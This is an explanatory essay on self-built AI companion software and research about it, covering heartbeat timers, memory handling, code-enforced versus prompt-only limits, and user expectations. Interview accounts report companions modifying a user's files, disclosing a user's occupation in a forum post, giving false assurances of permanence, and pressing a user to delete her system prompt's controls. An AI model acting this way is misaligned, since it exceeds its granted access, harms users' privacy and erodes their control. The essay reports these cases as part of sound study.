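*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) treats this dependence on a platform as a central part of living with a companion, and as something people have to negotiate. One of the 30 people Pang and colleagues interviewed had feared losing her AI partner to a platform that was "forever revising the terms of our belonging". The partner assured her that nothing bad could happen to them. But a chatbot has no control over its company's decisions, so its promise to stay isn't evidence that it will remain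 available.

Some people respond by moving to another service, and others by running a companion themselves. Pang and colleagues mention SillyTavern and KoboldAI, open-source programs whose large communities adjust models and prompts for romantic conversation. A model stored on the user's computer changes only when the user replaces it. That removes one source of surprise, but the user has to manage the memory, instructions and software that a company would otherwise provide.

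## What the source code of self-built companions shows

People who run a companion on their own software can read the rules that a company would keep private and change the ones they dislike, which should make the companion easier to predict. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) studied such rules and how people live with them. They read the code of twelve open-source projects and interviewed ten women who had built or modified a companion.

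Four of the projects (Miru, N.E.K.O, pulse and Psycheros) are complete agentic companions, which can act while the user is away. Another four (GAIA, Leon, OpenClaw and Sentient) are assistants for tasks such as reminders. The researchers included them because they use much the same machinery for a different purpose. Letta Code serves both purposes, and the last three are components that add memory or a timer to another program. The researchers picked these twelve from 93 eligible projects for their contrasts, so the selection can't show how common any design is.

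Feng and colleagues read the code but didn't run it, so they could tell whether a program contained a check that blocks messages at night, but not whether a model would follow an instruction in its prompt.

The ten women were 19 to 37 years old, and the researchers found them through their posts on one social media platform. Nine described the companion as a romantic partner, and six had never programmed before they started. All ten kept their own memory files or databases. Seven had a timer that ran the model without a message from them, and nine had companions that could message them first and act on files, devices or online services. These figures come from the women's own descriptions, which the researchers did not verify.

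### From a timer to a message

A chatbot normally responds only when someone writes to it, but an agentic companion needs another trigger, usually a timer called a heartbeat. One cycle in pulse works like this:

1. The timer runs out. Activity resets it, and the program respects quiet hours and a manual quiet mode.
2. The program gives the model a prompt that includes the current time, the time since the user last wrote, and notes from earlier wake-ups.
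3. The model chooses whether to explore something, create something, contact the user or rest.
4. The program carries out the choice.
5. The program saves a record of the wake-up with a short note, even if the model chose to rest.
6. The next wake-up's prompt includes that record.

The user's design ends at the third step. The user can set the timer, write the persona and edit the list of options, but the model picks from the list and writes most of the notes that influence its next pick.

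Suppose Dana builds a companion that wakes once an hour for 16 hours a day, and the model decides to write to her one time in ten. She will get an average of 1.6 messages a day. If the decisions are independent, she will get no messages on about 19% of days (0.9^16) and four or more on about 7%. Even if she knows all the code, she can't predict how many she will get tomorrow. In pulse, the decisions aren't independent, because each one leaves a note for the next. After three quiet afternoons, the model might stay silent to keep to the pattern, or it might write because it has been silent so long.

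The programs also give the model different information about the user's absence. In pulse, the time since the last message mainly keeps the model from answering a days-old remark as if it had just been sent. Miru's prompt suggests that silence may be a sign of restraint and a long absence a sign of coldness. While Miru is running, its variables for the user's mood and its own mood also change as the gap grows. Someone who leaves it open through a busy week may therefore find that its tone has changed when they return, even though they haven't changed any settings.

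A saved record can affect what a companion says later only if the program puts it back into a prompt. The component dylan-heartbeat can save diary entries about the times it stayed silent, but Feng and colleagues found no code that shows them to the model again. A pulse companion's program does put its notes back into the prompt, so the companion may tell the user what it "did" all afternoon.

### Who decides whether a message goes out

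The assistants send unprompted messages only for practical reasons. GAIA, for instance, acts only on explicit reminders and tracked tasks. Miru, by contrast, may send a light greeting just because the user has been quiet or hasn't answered the last message.

Some programs check the model's choice before anything reaches the user. Miru's model proposes a message, then the code checks conditions such as whether the user has been active recently. Sentient holds notifications during quiet hours, and N.E.K.O stops contact for a while after the user says goodbye. The code enforces these limits whatever the model writes. Some of GAIA's limits, however, are only instructions in its prompt. The prompt tells the model to end a mistaken background run without notifying the user, but nothing in the code prevents a notification.

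dylan-heartbeat sends messages by default. To stay silent, the model must output the marker NO_ACTION, and the program normally pushes any other text to the user's phone. If the model wrote "She's probably asleep, I'll leave her alone", the user would receive that sentence. If a companion woke every hour and omitted the marker once in 50 quiet wake-ups, it would send a stray message about every two days. If the program instead required a marker for sending, omitting it would leave a message unsent and wouldn't wake the user. Feng and colleagues recommend requiring a marker for sending.

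The systems differ just as much in what happens after a user says no.

| System | What follows a refusal | What makes it hold |
|---|---|---|
| N.E.K.O (companion) | A longer wait before the next invitation to a mini-game | Code |
| Leon (assistant) | Fewer suggestions of that kind and longer gaps between them | Code, once a model has classified the reply as a refusal |
| GAIA (assistant) | The prompt asks the model not to repeat the offer | The model's compliance |
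| Miru (companion) | The reply goes into records about the relationship | The model's later reading of those records |

A user who has read N.E.K.O's settings can predict what declining a game will do. In Leon, much depends on whether the model treats "maybe later" as a refusal. GAIA's rule works only if the model follows it, which tends to happen less reliably in long conversations. In Miru, a "not tonight" could make later greetings rarer, shyer or more coaxing, and the researchers found no code that shows the user the record's contents.

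Enforced limits are more reliable, but they cover only the cases a developer thought of. N.E.K.O's longer wait, for example, applies to game invitations but not to every kind of refusal. A requested limit can also work well if it favors restraint. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) describe Lita, a companion they built and ran for about a month with nine colleagues at a Japanese company. Before Lita sent an unprompted message, a second call to a model judged the draft against a list of reasons to speak or stay quiet, with the instruction "when in doubt, false". Of 57,038 candidate thoughts, Lita expressed 441, or less than 1%. It's less clear whether it chose the right ones. Users answered 22% of its unprompted messages within an hour, compared with 73% of its replies.

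A limit matters more when the companion can do things outside the chat. The Psycheros framework can connect to home automation, the chat service Discord and intimacy devices, according to its *User Guide*. One of the women Feng and colleagues interviewed found that her companion had modified files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection. She then changed its access to read-only. Assuming she set the permission correctly, the companion can no longer edit her files, whatever its persona or memories contain and however oddly the model behaves.

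Another woman's companion revealed her occupation in a forum post. She had it delete and revise the post, and it now generally consults her before posting. As far as the interview established, this is only an agreement with the model, which could still post without asking. The researchers observe that people tended to add enforced limits after something went wrong. The case of the damaged files fits this pattern, but ten interviews are too few to show how typical it is.

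### Memories the user never wrote

Builders can reread the personas they write, but a companion's memory is harder to keep track of because the model writes much of it.

GAIA's prompt limits evidence about the user to the user's own statements, which keeps the model's guesses from being treated as facts. Miru also stores impressions that the model forms during conversation. Psycheros' documentation, *Memory System & RAG*, describes a companion that writes its own memories. Under its prompt, these should be moments that matter emotionally or to the relationship.

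After Dana admits to skipping work, one system might record "Dana skipped work on Tuesday" and another "Dana avoids responsibility when she is stressed". If she asks for help planning a holiday a month later, the first record is probably irrelevant, but the second could lead the companion to ask what she is running away from. Her instruction not to judge her would be unchanged, and she couldn't tell from the chat that the stored record had prompted the question.

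Builders can at least compare such records with what they said. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) makes a similar comparison for ChatGPT, using GPT-4o to judge whether each stored memory follows from the messages behind it. Dana's second record would probably fail that test.

Deleting a memory may not do what the user expects either. When a fact changes, pulse and GAIA mark the old version as superseded and keep it. Leon hides a deleted record and erases it only after a retention period. In the component Ombre-Brain, memories fade over time unless they are important, emotionally intense or often recalled, and the weakest go into an archive. Under such a formula, the memory of a bitter quarrel might stay strong for longer than the name of the user's sister. Some entries are protected from fading, but for the rest, what the companion can easily recall depends on a score.

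Some programs also edit memory while the user is away. Sentient merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and may update its description of the user. OpenClaw has an optional job that moves recent material into long-term memory without notifying anyone. In pulse, the model keeps journals about itself, the user and their relationship. The program prompts the model to revise any entry that hasn't changed for 30 days, and emphasizes growth more after 90 days. Persona drift is usually accidental, but pulse prompts the model to change how it describes itself.

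### What people expect a chatbot to remember

Many people have only a vague idea of what a chatbot keeps. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mostly about ChatGPT. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means feeding stored text to a model.) Some believed that starting a new chat clears the memory. Others thought that their conversations became part of the model's training data. A third group was more accurate, describing software that selects or summarises what to keep. Several said they didn't know, and one AI researcher had never used the feature.

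*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), an audit that compares about 180,000 ChatGPT conversations with stored memory profiles, cites earlier research in which most users assumed that sensitive disclosures stay within one chat. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) documents the opposite mistake. Some users referred to earlier sessions that the model couldn't see, and one asked it to recover an earlier system message. Either belief could be right for one product and wrong for another, so users may be surprised by what a companion remembers or by what it doesn't.

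Someone who knows exactly what a companion has stored must still guess when it will come up. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, eight of them about memory. One asked for an iced drink on a hot day, and the companion reminded her not to have anything cold. Another was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked whether she was okay, because she had been low two days earlier. In a role-play, a character abandoned a life-or-death fight to comfort the user because it remembered the user's fear of thunder. These memories were broadly accurate, but the companions used them at the wrong time.

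The participants also disliked it when companions drew broad conclusions from small disclosures. One participant was sometimes outgoing, but the companion treated them as an introvert in every situation. Another thought that if a companion had to remember a passing mood, "one week is enough". But people also complained when a companion didn't use information they had given it on purpose. One wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, and others wanted to inspect, correct or delete what it had stored.

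Guo and colleagues turned these wishes into a long prompt called Reconsider. For each remembered item, it instructs the model to check whether the information still holds, whether the user permits its use, whether it adds anything, whether now is the right moment, and how much can be inferred from it. The model should then ignore the item, use it silently, mention it, or ask the user first. Across 80 invented situations and five models, two AI judges preferred the results to those of a short prompt, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. The gain was unclear for the GPT and Claude models.

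Much of the gain may have come from the long prompt's general advice on conversation. In a follow-up with two of the models, Guo and colleagues compared the full prompt with the same prompt without the memory rules. One judge preferred the full version by 55 to 46 and the other by 70 to 58, with the rest tied. Chance could easily produce either split. No human users rated the replies.

Reconsider also limits the model only by request. The forbidden memory stays in the model's input, next to an instruction to ignore it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a real barrier would require the program to remove the memory before the text reaches the model.

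### Memory code that never worked

An enforced rule can also fail if the code has a bug. Lita's memory had three parts: facts about each user, observations about their habits, and first-person notes about how Lita was changing. The program was supposed to compare each new observation or note with the old ones. If it found a match, it would add 0.1 to the old entry's confidence score, which started at 0.3, so that well-supported entries would rise to the top.

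The comparison required entries to share at least three words, and it identified words by splitting the text at spaces. Japanese doesn't normally put spaces between words, so the program treated each entry as a single long word. No entries matched, and all 586 kept a confidence of 0.3. Because the scores were all equal, the program discarded the oldest entries whenever it ran out of room. It kept 12 of 61 observations for the user who wrote most and 10 of 15 for the user who wrote least. Lita's code also included a weekly routine to condense Lita's notes about itself, but the program never called it.

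The nine colleagues saw little sign of this. On average, they rated Lita's recall of earlier conversations at 67% of the scale and its understanding of their interests at 50%. The first rating is fair because the store of facts worked, but the second concerns a part of memory that had discarded 74% of its observations. They could notice when Lita remembered or forgot something, but they couldn't see which observations had been discarded. Only one of the nine, however, endorsed Lita's claim that it was changing and growing through conversations with everyone.

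Ikeda and Ishikawa discovered the fault about four months after the trial, although they had built Lita themselves. Someone reading the code could easily have reported that Lita condensed its notes every week. Feng and colleagues guarded against this mistake by tracing each mechanism to specific lines of code and recording where they couldn't find a connection, as with the unread diary. Still, a fault may appear only in one language or only after a restart, as when the agent Paul lost his persona.

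### Surprise among people who knew the mechanism

Feng and colleagues interviewed a woman who had once mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a particular school. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion searched the school's website without being asked, which moved her deeply. The interviewer asked whether it made a difference that a program had triggered the search. She answered that the waking was programmed, but "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment".

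Her account of the mechanism is accurate up to the word "wanted". The timer ran the model, the model could search the web, and her remark about the school was presumably somewhere in its input. Together, these facts explain how the search could happen. But that input probably contained hundreds of other remarks, and nothing in the code singled out this one. She could have listed the kinds of things her companion might do that day without guessing that it would look up the school.

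Her knowledge therefore made the companion more predictable in one respect but not in another. The researchers report that the women experienced a choice left to the model as the companion's own. They don't claim that the model has wishes, and the women's experience doesn't show that it does.

The interviews can't show how often such surprises happen. Feng and colleagues asked specifically about moments the women had found moving or surprising, so uneventful wake-ups were less likely to come up. No one had recorded a prediction beforehand either, so the search was unrequested, but it wasn't a measured prediction error.

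### Builders who wanted independence

Some of these women would have been disappointed by a companion that did only what they foresaw. One said that the core of an AI partner, for her, was an independent personality, even a simulated one. Another built a file where her companion could record wishes it might never be able to fulfil. Without the file, she said, she could just have had the companion generate whatever she wanted.

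The woman with the school story worked hard to connect an email tool so that her companion could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. The companion used it only a few times, but she didn't regret the work. Prediction error is an odd measure of her success, because she designed the system so that she wouldn't know what it did.

Some software starts from the same idea. Psycheros' *Philosophy & First-Person Convention* states that "the entity owns their memories, identity, and choices" and asks builders to write identity files that define who the companion is rather than what it should do. Such a file leaves more of the companion's behavior up to the model than a list of instructions would.

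A third woman handed over control at her companion's urging. It told her that her system prompt was too controlling, like an instruction manual, and she deleted much of the text. She regarded this as a decision between partners, but the companion may have been partly repeating her own idea. Models tend to echo the people they talk to, and she had been discussing autonomy with the companion and had seen how other users went about it. Feng and colleagues worry about companions whose designs make such requests more persuasive.

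The same women wanted to know exactly what would happen when money, privacy or their files were involved. One let her companion order takeaway food freely but required it to ask before paying. The woman who had set up the private letters refused to give her companion a camera, even one that stored everything locally, because she wanted to look her best in front of her partner. She said she might consider a camera pointed elsewhere in response to a strong request.

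Feng and colleagues propose, roughly, that users needn't read a companion's diary but should always be able to inspect and correct its records about them and its actions towards the outside world. The private letters are a difficult case for this rule because they went to real people, who might receive something about the user that she had never read.

An independent companion also had to keep a character its user recognised. The woman who most valued an independent personality found that her companion no longer interpreted its memories or expressed itself in the familiar way. She suspected that the underlying model had changed but couldn't confirm it. Fixing code and lowering her expectations didn't help. By the time of the interview, she hadn't used the companion for about two months.
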